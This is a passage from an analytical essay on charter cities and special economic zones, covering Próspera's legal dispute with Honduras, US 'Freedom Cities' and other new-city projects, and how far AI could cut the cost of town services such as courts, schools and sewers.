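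Results outside China look weaker. In *Do Special Economic Zones Boost Employment?*, Limosani, Millemaci and colleagues (2025) combined 851 estimates from 33 studies. The simple average was a 24% increase in employment. But the least precise studies reported the largest gains, which often happens when disappointing results go unpublished. After correcting for this, they found an average effect of about 1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They predicted that careful, published studies would find a gain of about 10% in developing countries and an effect too small to detect in rich ones.

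Evidence from Africa is also mixed. *Reassessing the Role of Special Economic Zones in Africa* (Azuelos, Boubekeur and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 230 zones in 43 countries and found that zones helped firms export more sophisticated goods and reach more markets. But many African export zones operate below capacity, according to Aliu and colleagues. *Place-based Policies and Household Wealth in Africa* (Amalitinga Abagna, Hornok and Mulyukova) found that households near new zones in ten countries grew richer relative to the national average, with the gains mostly within 10 kilometers of a zone.

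### Shenzhen and Dubai were state projects

Supporters of charter cities often cite Shenzhen, which grew from a group of small towns and villages in 1980 into a city of more than 17 million. Shenzhen shows that giving one place different rules can have an enormous effect, but it is weak evidence for private rule because the Chinese state wrote the rules and appointed the people who applied them.

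Lu and colleagues describe a typical Chinese zone as run by a committee on behalf of the government that sponsors it. The committee handles project approval, local taxes, land, staffing and security. Regional officials' careers depend partly on how well the zone does, so the people who could close it gain from keeping it open. A private operator in Honduras or Nigeria would have to create that incentive by contract. Shenzhen also had a huge supply of workers from the rest of China and was next to Hong Kong, which provided much of the early investment.

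Dubai's government founded the Jebel Ali Free Zone in 1985 and still controls the company that runs it. It went further in law with the Dubai International Financial Centre, which opened in 2004. The center has its own civil and commercial law, in English, and courts staffed partly by judges from Britain and other common-law countries. This is close to what Romer and Gebel want for their cities, but Dubai kept control of the foreign rules and judges it imported. The emirate's ruler appoints the judges, and the federal law that exempts the center from the country's civil and commercial law doesn't exempt it from criminal law.

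Shenzhen and Dubai tell us little about whether a company could hold such powers against a government that wanted them back.

### What operates and what is only planned

The newer projects range from a working hotel to a website with members. The table separates what exists from what the founders hope to build.

| Project | What exists | Land | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network School, Malaysia | A campus for a few hundred people | A hotel | Malaysia's |
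| Edge Esmeralda, California | A village for four weeks a year | Venues in an existing town | California's and US federal law |
| Gelephu Mindfulness City, Bhutan | An old town, new laws and early construction | More than 1,000 square kilometers | Its own, under Bhutan's king |
| Esmeralda, California | Planning applications | 266 acres | California's and US federal law |
| California Forever | Farmland and planning applications | More than 60,000 acres | California's and US federal law |
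| Praxis | An online membership | None as of 2025 | That of wherever members live |

Srinivasan's Network School is the most established of the network-state projects. In 2025, a bed in a shared room cost around $1,500 a month, including food. Communities built around cryptocurrencies pay for events there. The movement's newsletter, Nodes Digest, reported in *Próspera at WFZO, Ipê's Breakout Year, Gelephu's Crypto Fast Track* that followers of two rival blockchains, Solana and Ethereum, held consecutive month-long programs on the campus in spring 2026. The school has a 24-hour gym, three meals a day and a daycare. An essay summarized in Nodes Digest's *Edge Esmeralda Opens, Q-Day Comes to NS, Próspera Posts Operational Numbers* argues that the network-state movement spends too much time on theories of government and too little on practical services like these. The school's success supports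 that view, but its management has no more power over guests than a hotel's management does.

Organizers of temporary villages ask for even less. Edge Esmeralda used venues in Healdsburg, a wine town north of San Francisco, from May 30 to June 27, 2026, for the third year running. Nodes Digest reported that the event's organizers expected more than 800 people from over 90 countries. Everyone who stayed several days could have an AI agent to manage their schedule, introduce them to others and help them take part in community decisions. Researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand to test how well the agents worked. The agents could save the organizers a lot of work, but the town and county still supplied the police, water and roads, so the experiment could show only that AI helps run a large event.

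Nodes Digest reports that focus group participants in several experimental communities accepted centralized decisions and objected mainly when organizers had promised them more democracy.

The people behind Edge Esmeralda also want to build a permanent town, called Esmeralda, in nearby Cloverdale. Part of the site is former industrial land where the soil and groundwater are being cleaned up. By May 2026 they had submitted a development agreement, design standards, environmental documents and a map of the plots for official review. The plans would not give the town a different legal system.

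California Forever is far larger and well funded. Its backers, who include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, spent more than $900 million buying farmland in Solano County, between San Francisco and Sacramento. The company needed local voters to approve a new city there, but withdrew its ballot measure in 2024 when it faced strong opposition. In 2025 it instead asked the small municipality of Suisun City to annex much of the land, which would have room for about 400,000 people. The result would be an ordinary Californian city, with an elected council and the same taxes as its neighbors.

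The founders of Praxis want to build a new city with considerable independence. They have recruited thousands of members online, but as of 2025 they had neither land nor a government willing to grant that independence. In 2024 they announced $525 million in financing, most of which investors would release only as the project met its targets. They have considered sites from the Mediterranean to Greenland, and in 2025 they proposed a city for defense and space companies near a military launch site in California.

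Gelephu has the strongest legal powers of these projects and is the least private. Bhutan's king announced it in 2023, and a former prime minister serves as its governor. It borrows its company law from Singapore and its financial regulations from Abu Dhabi. The town of Gelephu had about 10,000 people at the last census, in 2017, and planners hope the new city will eventually hold a million. In December 2025, Bhutan pledged up to 10,000 bitcoin to finance it, then worth close to $900 million. In 2026 it introduced a fast track for cryptocurrency and financial firms already licensed in Singapore, Hong Kong or Abu Dhabi, according to Nodes Digest. Gelephu's regulators use the foreign license to shorten their own checks but still make the final decision.

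Some investors are still looking for a country to host a project. Pronomos Capital, the venture fund of Patri Friedman, who earlier promoted floating cities, is exploring sites in Africa. Rodriguez (2026) defends such projects in *Privatized cities are experiments in freedom, not feudalism*, but concedes that the organizers of the most serious ones know they need a national government's permission. The Honduran projects, the best known of which is Próspera, are the only private ones that have had both residents and broad powers to make their own rules. A later Honduran government tried to take those powers away.

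### The American "Freedom Cities"

The largest proposal for new jurisdictions in a rich country comes from the United States. In a campaign video in 2023, Donald Trump promised a contest to charter up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. The Colorado Sun reported in June 2025 that Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman support the Freedom Cities Coalition, which lobbies for the idea. The Charter Cities Institute, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the Frontier Foundation have done much of the planning. AEI, a free-market think tank, is mainly interested in housing, while the Frontier Foundation wants each city to specialize in an industry such as semiconductors, drones or nuclear energy.

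The foundation thinks each city would need about 50,000 acres, more than three times the area of Manhattan. The government's land bureau can sell or exchange small parcels by itself, but a transfer on that scale takes an act of Congress, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Freedom Cities’ Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump* (2025). Tom W. Bell, who designed the "double democracy" city, has worked with the foundation on the legal case. He relies on the Constitution's property clause, which lets Congress make the rules for federal land. The government would keep underlying ownership through a trust, while companies and individuals could hold title to plots.

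In Bell's version, three cabinet secretaries would govern the cities, which would be exempt from the tax code and nearly all federal environmental, health-care and labor laws. The surrounding state would have about as much say over them as it has over a military base. Andrew Mergen, an environmental lawyer at Harvard, told Bloomberg Law that Congress probably has the power to do this, though it has never exempted anything so large from environmental law.

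The Colorado Sun described a draft Freedom Cities Act that would give developers 99-year leases, create a board to oversee the cities' self-regulation, and let residents vote on local matters. Part of its legal basis is the Antiquities Act of 1906, although presidents mostly use that law to protect land from development. The leases would give investors a contract that courts could enforce, but a later Congress could repeal the regulatory exemptions that attracted companies to the cities.

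Members of both parties objected to losing public land, as did environmental groups and hikers, cyclists and ranchers who use it. In June 2025, Senator Mike Lee of Utah tried to put sales of federal land into a budget bill. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that an early version would need 60 votes rather than a simple majority, and Lee withdrew the plan after several rewrites. Jeff Hurd, a Republican who represents western Colorado, had already voted against a separate sale of land in Nevada and Utah.

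The sites also turned out to be poor. The coalition wanted a city of 370,000 people on about 155 square miles of desert north of Grand Junction, Colorado. City councilman Scott Beilfuss told The Colorado Sun that the ground was unstable clay and there wasn't enough water. AEI had identified 21 possible sites in Colorado, but ranchers held grazing rights on all of them, and the Senate bill excluded such land. Edward Pinto, co-director of the institute's housing program, concluded that the opportunity in Colorado was "nil".

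The proposal has made little visible progress since. In April 2025, the acting head of the land bureau said the bureau had not seen any specific plan. By July 2026, no law mentioned Freedom Cities, according to Watching America's *Donald Trump's 'Freedom Cities' Aren't Working Out* (2026), a translated commentary from the German newspaper *taz*. The commentary is openly hostile to the idea, but it cites a finding by the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Trump had not used the term since the 2023 campaign. Nobody has started building, even though the federal government owns the land and could change the rules by itself, and some of the richest people in the country support the plan.

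### Permission, land and residents

The projects that operate today use buildings or towns that already existed, and they are close to places where people want to be. The Network School is a short trip from Singapore, and Healdsburg is under two hours from San Francisco, which fits the finding by Frick and colleagues that zones near a big city do better. The projects' hosts also have little reason to object, because each project either obeys ordinary law or, like Gelephu, belongs to the state.

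Lack of permission has stopped or delayed most of the others. California Forever had land and money but lacked voter support. Esmeralda is waiting for official approval, and Freedom Cities need Congress to act. Even projects with a powerful sponsor face this problem. In 2026, the United States negotiated with the Philippines over a 4,000-acre zone for minerals, manufacturing and data infrastructure, and Philippine officials insisted that it stay under local law with no special legal arrangement, as Nodes Digest reported.

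A project can buy farmland fairly easily but can't buy the right to govern it. Praxis has neither land nor that right. In Colorado, the land lacked things the project needed, and other people were using it. Deschutes County, Oregon, is another proposed location for a Freedom City. Phil Chang, a county commissioner, told Bloomberg Law that the cost of materials, a shortage of workers, and missing roads and pipes held back housing there, not a lack of available land. AI might eventually lower construction costs through better robots, but this would be separate from any savings on administration.

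Projects can fail to attract residents even when everything else is in place. The Network School's hotel is in Forest City, which a Chinese company planned for 700,000 people with the local sultan's support. The development had land, permission and a budget of about $100 billion, but it was still mostly empty in 2023. Around 1980, Exxon's oil-shale project was supposed to bring 1.75 million people to western Colorado. It collapsed in 1982, and its company town, Battlement Mesa, has 5,402 residents today. Governments have also struggled to attract residents to hundreds of zones. Using AI to issue permits within a minute would be of little use in a place where nobody has moved.

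None of these projects stalled because clerks, judges or regulators cost too much. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that permission, land and residents have mattered more. A group that realizes it can't afford courts and clinics may never announce a project, so its failure would go unrecorded. The places that do operate have also avoided most of the cost. Malaysia provides the Network School's courts and police, and Sonoma County provides Edge Esmeralda's. A project that left its host's legal system would have to pay for its own.

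High costs may also help explain why residents stay away. A family is unlikely to move to a town without a school or a doctor, and a small town can't easily pay for either. The Network School's daycare probably does more to attract parents than its founder's theory of the state does. If AI could provide decent schooling and basic medical care for a few hundred people, it might help a new town attract residents in its early years. The town would still need a government willing to host it.

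A jurisdiction can also cut administrative costs without AI by relying on another jurisdiction's regulators. When Gelephu accepts a Singaporean license as evidence that a firm is sound, Singapore's regulators have already done much of the checking. Romer had proposed a similar arrangement for poor countries. Private founders could borrow rules and regulators in the same way, but unlike Bhutan's king, they would first need a state's permission to apply those rules.

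## What does Próspera in Honduras show about the power of the host state?

Honduras let a company write Próspera's laws, set its taxes and found its court. A later government withdrew that permission in 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that it had never been valid. Próspera was still open in late 2026, probably in part because closing it could cost Honduras a lot of money. But few people live there, and the Honduran state has no single policy toward it.

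### How Honduras came to allow it

Honduras was the first country to pass a law for charter cities. In 2011 its Congress amended the constitution to allow "special development regions" with broad autonomy. Romer advised the government but left in 2012, complaining about a lack of transparency. Opponents filed more than 50 constitutional challenges, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history strongly critical of the zones. In October 2012 the Supreme Court struck the law down.

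Congress responded in December by dismissing four judges of the court's constitutional chamber, all of whom had ruled against the regions. A month later it amended the constitution again, and in 2013 it passed the ZEDE law, which revived most of the original plan. The Supreme Court upheld this version in 2014. *Honduras Próspera*, Próspera International's own account, stresses that the court was unanimous and that 102 of 128 deputies voted for the law. It leaves out the dismissal of the judges, the later repeal and the 2024 ruling.

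The law put the zones under a Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices, known as CAMP. The executive appointed its members, and Tercera Información describes them as loyal to Juan Orlando Hernández, who led Congress in 2012 and then became president. An American court later sentenced Hernández to 45 years in prison for drug trafficking. The zones' association with him probably made them easier for his opponents to attack.

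### Who makes the rules

CAMP approved Próspera in December 2017 and its charter the following year. The zone has a council of nine trustees, and CAMP appoints its chief official, the "technical secretary". Residents are eventually supposed to elect five of the trustees, while the company that promotes and organizes the zone appoints the other four. Seven of the nine seats were filled in 2026.

A new rule needs the technical secretary's signature, six votes on the nine-member council and, in most cases, a separate review by CAMP. So even after residents elect all five of their trustees, the four company appointees can block any rule by voting together. Próspera International says the appointees' seats protect long-term decisions from short-term politics.

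Residents gain more say as the zone grows. Once there are 1,000 residents, they may nominate the technical secretary and replace the human-rights ombudsman by referendum. At 10,000, they may repeal any rule by direct vote. Tom W. Bell, whose "double democracy" also relied on a popular veto, calls this "corrective democracy". The first few hundred residents have very little power under this system, although everyone who comes later will inherit the early rules.

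The zone borrows most of its ordinary law. Its code adapts model laws and legal summaries by American lawyers' organizations, and its land registry follows principles from New Zealand and Australia. A company in a regulated industry can choose Honduran regulation, the regulation of any of about thirty mostly rich countries, or a rule written for it with Próspera's agreement. Minicircle, an American biotech company, has used this freedom to offer a gene therapy that US regulators have not approved. Honduran criminal law still applies in the zone.

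Taxes in Próspera are low. People pay an effective 5% on their income, and companies pay an effective 1%. There is a 1% tax on the value of land and a sales tax that works out at about 2.5% of the final price. In the rest of Honduras, the top rate of income tax is 25% and the general sales tax is 15%. Próspera also promises to cap its total tax take at 7.5% of the zone's output, but only from 2030 or once more than 50,000 people live there, whichever comes later.

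The Próspera Arbitration Center hears disputes unless the parties choose another forum. Its senior judges include retired judges from Arizona. The zone's rules give it 60 days to decide many cases, while Próspera International puts the Honduran average at about 20 months. That speed helps companies arguing over an invoice, but a resident with a complaint against the zone's operator might worry about the center's independence, because the center is one of the companies suing Honduras alongside the operator.

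### 255 people and 483 companies

Próspera International counted 2,399 residents in March 2026, but only 255 of them lived in the zone. The rest, 422 "e-residents" and 1,722 "limited e-residents", have only a legal connection to it. There were 483 legal entities, nearly two for every person living there. The school had 53 students.

On these numbers, Próspera is mainly an online company registry with a small seaside community. That may be a decent business, but ordinary states also let people register companies online. Estonia's e-residency program, for example, has signed up more than 100,000 people since 2014. A company registered in Próspera also needs banks, customers and tax offices elsewhere to accept its papers, and some may hesitate because Honduras's highest court considers the zone's legal basis void.

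Total residents rose by 128% in a year and legal entities by 140%, so the court ruling did not stop people from signing up. But about seven in ten residents are limited e-residents, so the growth is weak evidence that many people are moving in.

Próspera's tax base is tiny. If all 255 physical residents earned $50,000 a year, the 5% income tax would raise about $640,000, enough to pay for a few officials and perhaps one retired judge. The $50,000 figure is invented and probably generous, since some residents are children. Gebel expected a private city to break even at around 10,000 people, and Próspera has less than 3% of that number. For now it must rely mostly on investors' money and on income from property and services.

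AI might make it cheaper to govern so few people, but Próspera had already cut the cost by copying laws, moving much of its administration online and relying on other countries' regulations. These savings did not help it when Hondurans elected a government that wanted to abolish the zones.

### Repeal, ruling and a closed building

Xiomara Castro won the presidential election of November 2021 after campaigning against the ZEDEs. In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the ZEDE law. It also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but an amendment needs a second vote in the next yearly session. Congress never held that vote, so the zones remained in the constitution.

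The company had expected to lose political support at some point and had several defenses. The law required a two-thirds vote for any substantial change, but that did not stop a unanimous Congress. The company also had a contract with Honduras, an "agreement for legal stability" from March 2021, which the two sides amended on November 18, ten days before the election. An investor could call this sensible preparation, but a Honduran who voted for Castro could equally call it an attempt by an outgoing government to bind the next one.

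Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), its main filing against the state, argues that Honduras had promised the company fifty years of stability. That promise had to last through about twelve four-year presidential terms and about seven Supreme Courts, since Congress elects the whole court every seven years. It did not last past the first change of ruling party.

On September 20, 2024, the Supreme Court declared the entire ZEDE framework unconstitutional. The ruling treated the zones as if they had never been lawful, so it went much further than the repeal. Honduras Próspera Inc. calls the court "stacked" and the decision deeply flawed. Opponents of the zones can make a similar charge against the 2014 decision that upheld them, because Congress had by then dismissed the judges who rejected the first version. Investors therefore had little reason to treat either ruling as final.

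Armed police closed one of the project's office buildings the following month. The company describes the state's conduct after the ruling as harassment and interference. The state's legal position, stated by its attorney general in 2026, is that no act or appointment under the ZEDE framework is valid. If that is right, a building that relies on a permit from the zone has no valid permit.

Yet Honduras Próspera Inc. also acknowledges that the authorities stopped short of forcing the zone to shut down. The company's legal argument gave them a reason to hold back. It argues that if Honduras takes the position that the company's rights no longer exist, then Honduras has unlawfully expropriated its investment. Sending the police to close the whole zone would have strongly supported that claim. Leaving the company's rights in doubt was less risky for the state and still hurt the company, which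 says the dispute made it harder to raise money and attract businesses.

### The case against Honduras

Investor-state arbitration lets a foreign investor sue a state before a tribunal instead of in the state's own courts. Próspera's case is at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Honduras Próspera Inc. and two other American companies, a land company and Próspera's arbitration center, brought it in December 2022. They rely on their contract and on CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, Central American countries and the Dominican Republic.

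The companies say that Honduras invited them in, promised them stability and then broke that promise, violating its duty to treat investors fairly. They also invoke a clause that entitles American investors to treatment as good as investors from any other country receive. According to the companies, Honduras's treaty with Kuwait guarantees Kuwaiti investors fifty years of legal stability, so Americans must get the same. They bring these claims alongside the expropriation claim and others under the contract and the zone's charter.

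Honduras has serious arguments. CAFTA-DR ties fair treatment to a minimum standard in customary international law, and the United States has often argued in other cases that frustrating an investor's expectations does not by itself breach this standard. An annex adds that regulation for a legitimate public purpose, such as health or the environment, counts as indirect expropriation only in rare circumstances. Restoring a constitution might be such a purpose. But the repeal targeted a few zones whose investors the state had recruited, and the contract explicitly promised stability.

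Honduras began with a procedural objection that the companies should have gone through its own courts first. ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) explains why this objection was hard to win. International law normally requires foreigners to try the local courts first, but under the ICSID Convention, a state that agrees to arbitration gives up that requirement unless it says otherwise. Costa Rica and Guatemala had told ICSID that they were keeping some version of it, but Honduras apparently had not. Only five of 409 investment treaties concluded between 1990 and 1997 contained such a requirement. According to a leading commentary that the tribunal cites, no state had won at ICSID on this ground up to 2022.

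The tribunal rejected Honduras's objection in February 2025. If it had upheld the objection, the companies would have had to take their complaint to the Honduran courts, and the country's highest court had just declared the zones void.

In March 2026 the tribunal ruled on whether to split the case and decide objections to its authority before the claims themselves. States often want this because they might win early and avoid an argument about money. By September the tribunal's members were planning to visit Roatán and the mainland city of La Ceiba in October to inspect what the companies had built, according to Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*. The planned visit suggests they were already gathering evidence on the investments.

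### Why the claim is $10.8 billion in some reports and $1.6 billion in others

The larger figure dates from 2022, when the companies filed their case and put their losses at up to $10.775 billion, almost a third of Honduras's yearly economic output. The smaller figure may come from a later valuation by the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, which the companies hired to calculate damages for their memorial of October 2025. Honduras owes neither sum unless the tribunal rules against it.

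Such figures can vary a lot because they mostly measure profits that nobody has earned yet. The consultants estimate what the business would have been worth if Honduras had kept its promises, then subtract what it is worth now. They use an "income approach", which adds up expected future earnings and discounts them, because a dollar in thirty years is worth less than a dollar today and may never be earned. Suppose a zone would earn $100 million a year for fifty years. At a discount rate of 5%, those earnings are worth about $1.8 billion today. At 15%, a rate an investor might demand in a risky country, they are worth about $670 million.

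The more the companies stress that Honduras is unstable, the higher the discount rate a tribunal might use and the smaller the damages. They can answer that the state promised stability and should not profit from its own unreliability.

Tribunals have also disagreed about whether to count future profits when a business has barely started. In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), a tribunal refused to do so for a landfill that had never operated. It awarded about $17 million, roughly what the investor had spent, rather than the $90 million or so the investor had asked for. In *Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan* (2019), another tribunal did count future profits and awarded about $4 billion, before interest, for an unbuilt mine. A mine is easier to value than a city, because geologists can measure the ore and copper has a world price, while Próspera's future income depends on how many people would have moved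 there. An award closer to *Metalclad* is therefore quite plausible, though the size of the *Tethyan* award still gives Honduras reason to worry.

The companies' first request is for restitution, meaning that Honduras should restore their rights, with money only as an alternative.

### A new government with two policies

Nasry Asfura, from the same party as Hernández, became president in January 2026. His government soon moved to reassure investors by rejoining the ICSID Convention, which Honduras had left in August 2024. ABC Color's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry announced the new ratification on July 17, 2026. Membership resumed on August 16, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026). The president of the central bank told the newspaper that membership helps to provide clear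 rules.

Neither move affected Próspera's case much. Under the convention, a state that leaves is still bound by any consent to arbitration it gave earlier, so the case continued throughout. Leaving mainly threatened future investors, and even they could have used CAFTA-DR's other arbitration options.

The government may also have made a deal directly with the zone. In *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, Pineda (2026) reports that the economic development minister signed an agreement with Próspera's technical secretary, Jorge Colindres, on July 17. The agreement supposedly recognizes the zone as a contact point and agent for international investors, and Próspera is to promote projects in energy, tourism, property and data centers. The editorial opposes the deal and is the only account of these terms, so the details are uncertain. If the account is accurate, a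 ministry agreed to work with an institution that the Supreme Court says has no legal existence. Próspera was still finding partners that month, agreeing to work on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

Two months later, another part of the state accused Colindres of treason. The zone had sworn in Alberto Hernández Franks as its "civil prosecutor", a title that made the zone look very much like a government. The attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, filed a criminal complaint against both men for treason and usurping public functions, and Quintero reports that he relied on the 2024 ruling. The attorney general's office represents the state but does not bring criminal charges, so public prosecutors must decide whether the case goes further.

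Only days before, Aspra had still seen some room for an understanding, and the office had first considered talks with Próspera to settle the wider dispute, according to Lopez (2026), *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*. The director of the National Anti-Corruption Council (CNA) also called for talks, saying that the ruling was a starting point but had left matters unresolved, according to Ortega (2026), *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede*. The day after news of the complaint, Próspera proposed negotiations that would include the attorney general's office, as El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reported.

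So a friendly president did not make the zone safe. The Supreme Court's ruling still stands, and any official who dislikes the zone can use the ruling against it. To make Próspera legally secure, the government would probably have to amend the constitution, find a new legal basis that the court would accept, or persuade a later court to reverse the ruling.

### The neighbors

The village of Crawfish Rock, home to English-speaking Black islanders, lies next to Próspera on Roatán. Some villagers have complained that nobody properly told them a self-governing zone was coming. They have also feared losing their homes, because the ZEDE law let the state expropriate land for the zones. Erick Brimen, chief executive of Honduras Próspera Inc., has promised never to take expropriated land. The company says it had support from neighboring communities and local authorities in 2018 and 2019, and that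 it has invested in those communities' development.

Brimen's promise may well be sincere, but villagers have to trust it much as the company had to trust Honduras. A new owner or a shortage of money can change company policy, and the villagers would then have no investment treaty to fall back on.

The zone also has land at Satuyé, in La Ceiba. Pineda objects that Próspera will promote projects there, on the territory of the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people, without first consulting them. Honduras has ratified an international convention that requires such consultation. The editorial also warns that new resorts, housing and industry will compete with Hondurans for water, electricity and roads that are already in short supply. The company replies that the project brings investment and jobs to a poor country. That could be true of Honduras as a whole even if a particular village ends up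 with less water, which a census of e-residents wouldn't show.

These communities have no formal part in the arbitration between the companies and the state. In January 2025 the tribunal turned down three requests from outsiders to submit arguments, at least for the time being.

### What a treaty can and cannot protect

A treaty makes it more expensive for a host state to revoke a zone's legal status. Honduras faces a possible bill that creditors can try to collect in more than 150 countries by seizing the state's commercial property. This threat seems to have had some effect, since a hostile government spent nearly four years attacking the zone without shutting it. That government may also have held back for other reasons, such as to avoid a confrontation with the United States.

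The threat of an award is a weaker deterrent for politicians than for the country, because politicians may leave office before the award is due. If a government thinks it has a 40% chance of losing $1.6 billion, the expected cost is $640 million, a strong reason to leave the zone alone. But Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022, and Castro left office in January 2026 with the case undecided, so a different government will have to pay any award. Olson's ruler with a short time horizon would find repeal attractive under those conditions.

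Late compensation is also worth less to investors. At 8% interest, a 50% chance of recovering a $300 million loss eight years later is worth about $81 million today, little more than a quarter of the loss. Honduran investors can't bring CAFTA-DR claims against their own state, and a resident who has to leave a home and a job in Próspera may have no investment to claim for.

A treaty can't keep a zone open against the host state's will. Under CAFTA-DR, a tribunal that orders a state to return property must let the state pay money instead. The companies' contract might allow a broader order, but the ICSID Convention requires courts in other countries to enforce only the part of an award that concerns money. No foreign court will enforce an order to reopen an office on Roatán or reinstate a technical secretary.

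If AI made a zone much more profitable, revoking its status would cause larger lost profits and cost the host state more, but the zone would also be a more tempting target.

An award can, however, give an investor something to bargain with. After Pakistan lost the *Tethyan Copper* case, it negotiated with Barrick, one of the mine's two owners, and in 2022 they agreed to revive the project. Pakistani public bodies received half of the new company. Próspera could likewise offer to give up part of an award in return for a new legal status. Honduras would still decide which powers to offer, and a later Congress could withdraw them.

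## Can AI supply the services that governments provide?

AI can already do a lot of a government's paperwork, and it is starting to take on routine medicine and teaching. It helps much less with pipes, roads and fire engines. An American town spends most of its money on services that need people or equipment on site, so even very good AI would cut total spending by less than you might expect from its skill at office work.

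Government work falls into roughly three kinds. Paperwork and decisions include keeping registries, issuing permits, collecting taxes and paying benefits. Professional services, such as courts, health care and teaching, need trained judgment and usually a legally responsible person. Physical systems include water, power, roads and fire protection. Private companies supplied all of these long before AI agents existed, and two cities show how well that can work.

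### Sandy Springs and its contractors

Sandy Springs, a suburb of Atlanta with about 100,000 residents, became a city in 2005 with two employees and one large outsourcing contract. It had only months to set up a government, according to Rough Draft Atlanta's *Sandy Springs to bring most government services in house* (2019). Governing magazine reported that a University of Georgia study had estimated the city would need 828 employees. The engineering firm CH2M Hill won both the administrative and the technical work after showing that the city would save $2.3 million by using a single contractor. The city kept its police and fire departments public.

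The single contract was expensive. When it came up for renewal around 2010, the city divided the work among several firms and estimated that this saved about $7 million a year, according to the City of Sandy Springs' *Public-Private Partnership*. In 2019 the city asked for bids again, and they were well above the cost of using its own staff. It brought most services in-house, including finance, planning permission, IT, parks and the municipal court, and expected to save more than $14 million over five years. In 2025, city managers put the actual savings at nearly $26 million.

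These are the city's own figures. The $14 million is the difference between the cost of public provision and the private bids of 2019, when the labor market was tight, so it doesn't prove that contracting was a mistake in 2005. The mayor said the city would ask private firms to bid again when prices improved, and contractors still maintain its streets and run its call center. The City of Sandy Springs (2021) reports that it kept more than 84% of the contractors' staff.

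Nearby cities had similar experiences. Mike Davis, a former mayor of Dunwoody, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would have been "foolish" to start the city in 2008 without outside firms. But after a few years, senior managers who worked for the city but were paid by a company were struggling with "two masters".

A new town can buy a working administration within months, without AI. A town of 2,000 that can't afford a full-time planner or auditor can already hire one for a few days a month, and AI would lower the price. Sandy Springs saved money because its city council could reject a bid, split a contract or hire the staff itself. In a city owned by a company, the operator is both the council and the contractor, so residents who think the price is too high can only complain or move out.

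Oliver Porter, who drew up the original Sandy Springs plan, said in 2019 that he had no regrets about starting with private contractors (Rough Draft Atlanta, *Founders of the Sandy Springs model of government comment on shift*, 2019). An Oliver Porter, apparently the same man, now sits on Próspera's council.

### Gurgaon inside and outside the gates

In Gurgaon, southwest of Delhi, private firms went much further and supplied most of the physical infrastructure. Gurgaon was a small town around 1980 and had almost 900,000 people by 2011. The state of Haryana let private developers assemble large tracts of land there, and the city had no municipal corporation until 2008. Shruti Rajagopalan and Alexander Tabarrok studied the result in *Lessons from Gurgaon, India's Private City* (2014).

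They found that services worked well inside the developers' property lines. Housing estates and office parks had their own backup power, water, drains, rubbish collection and guards. One developer even ran a fire service that, unlike the public one, was equipped for tall buildings. Services were much worse between the properties. There was no complete sewer network, so trucks carried waste away from some estates and dumped it on open land or in rivers. Good private roads led onto bad public ones. Each estate ran its own diesel generators, which cost more and polluted more than a large power plant would have, and private wells drained the shared groundwater.

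An example shows why profit-seeking developers didn't fix this. Suppose ten developers could share a sewage plant for $5 million or each build a small one for $1 million. Sharing would save each developer $500,000. But a developer who pays $100,000 to have the sewage dumped in a ditch does better still, because other people bear most of the harm. Someone has to make all ten pay, and in Gurgaon nobody did. The state shares the blame, since it collected fees from developers for trunk roads and sewers but was slow to build them.

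Rajagopalan and Tabarrok conclude that private cities should be larger. They point to Jamshedpur, in eastern India, where the Tata steel company has long run services for most of the city, and run them well by Indian standards. A company that owns a whole city has a reason to keep even the ditches clean, because foul ones reduce the rent it can collect.

This supports a charter city on one large site more than Srinivasan's network state, whose scattered buildings would all rely on someone else's sewers. Even a large zone has an outer edge, where its river, aquifer and power line continue into the host state. AI could read the meters, calculate each owner's fair share and perhaps speed up the negotiations, but the developers would still need somebody with the power to stop them from dumping.

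### What a town pays for

After the change, Sandy Springs had 482 positions. About 183 came from the contractors and ten others were in administration, which leaves 289 in the police and fire departments. The contracts the city dropped were worth $21 million, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. If that was a yearly figure, each of the contractors' jobs cost about $115,000.

But Sandy Springs pays for only some of the government services its residents use. Fulton County runs the schools and the sewers, and Atlanta supplies the water. A private jurisdiction would have to provide these or buy them from its host. The table starts with Sandy Springs' spending and adds rough figures for a typical American town of 100,000. These figures are based on 15,000 public-school pupils at $16,000 each, close to the national averages, and $1,000 a year for water and sewage from each of 40,000 households.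 The $20 million for streets, vehicles and buildings is a guess.

"Desk work" here means reading, writing, calculating and deciding that a person could do remotely. Its share of each line is also an estimate.

| Service | Cost, $ million a year | Share that is desk work | Desk work, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| City offices, court and parks | 22 | 70% | 15.4 |
| Police and fire | 33 | 20% | 6.6 |
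| Streets, vehicles and buildings | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Water and sewage | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Schools | 240 | 25% | 60 |
| Total | 355 | 25% | 88 |

Schools are the largest expense, and the share of their costs that goes to desk work is the least obvious. Teaching is thinking work, but a teacher of seven-year-olds also has to be in the room. In a 2018 OECD survey, American teachers said they spent about 60% of their working hours in class. The rest goes largely on planning, marking and administration, which AI could do from anywhere. Teachers account for perhaps half of a school's costs, and buses, buildings and assistants account for much of the remainder, so a quarter of the total is a reasonable guess for desk work.

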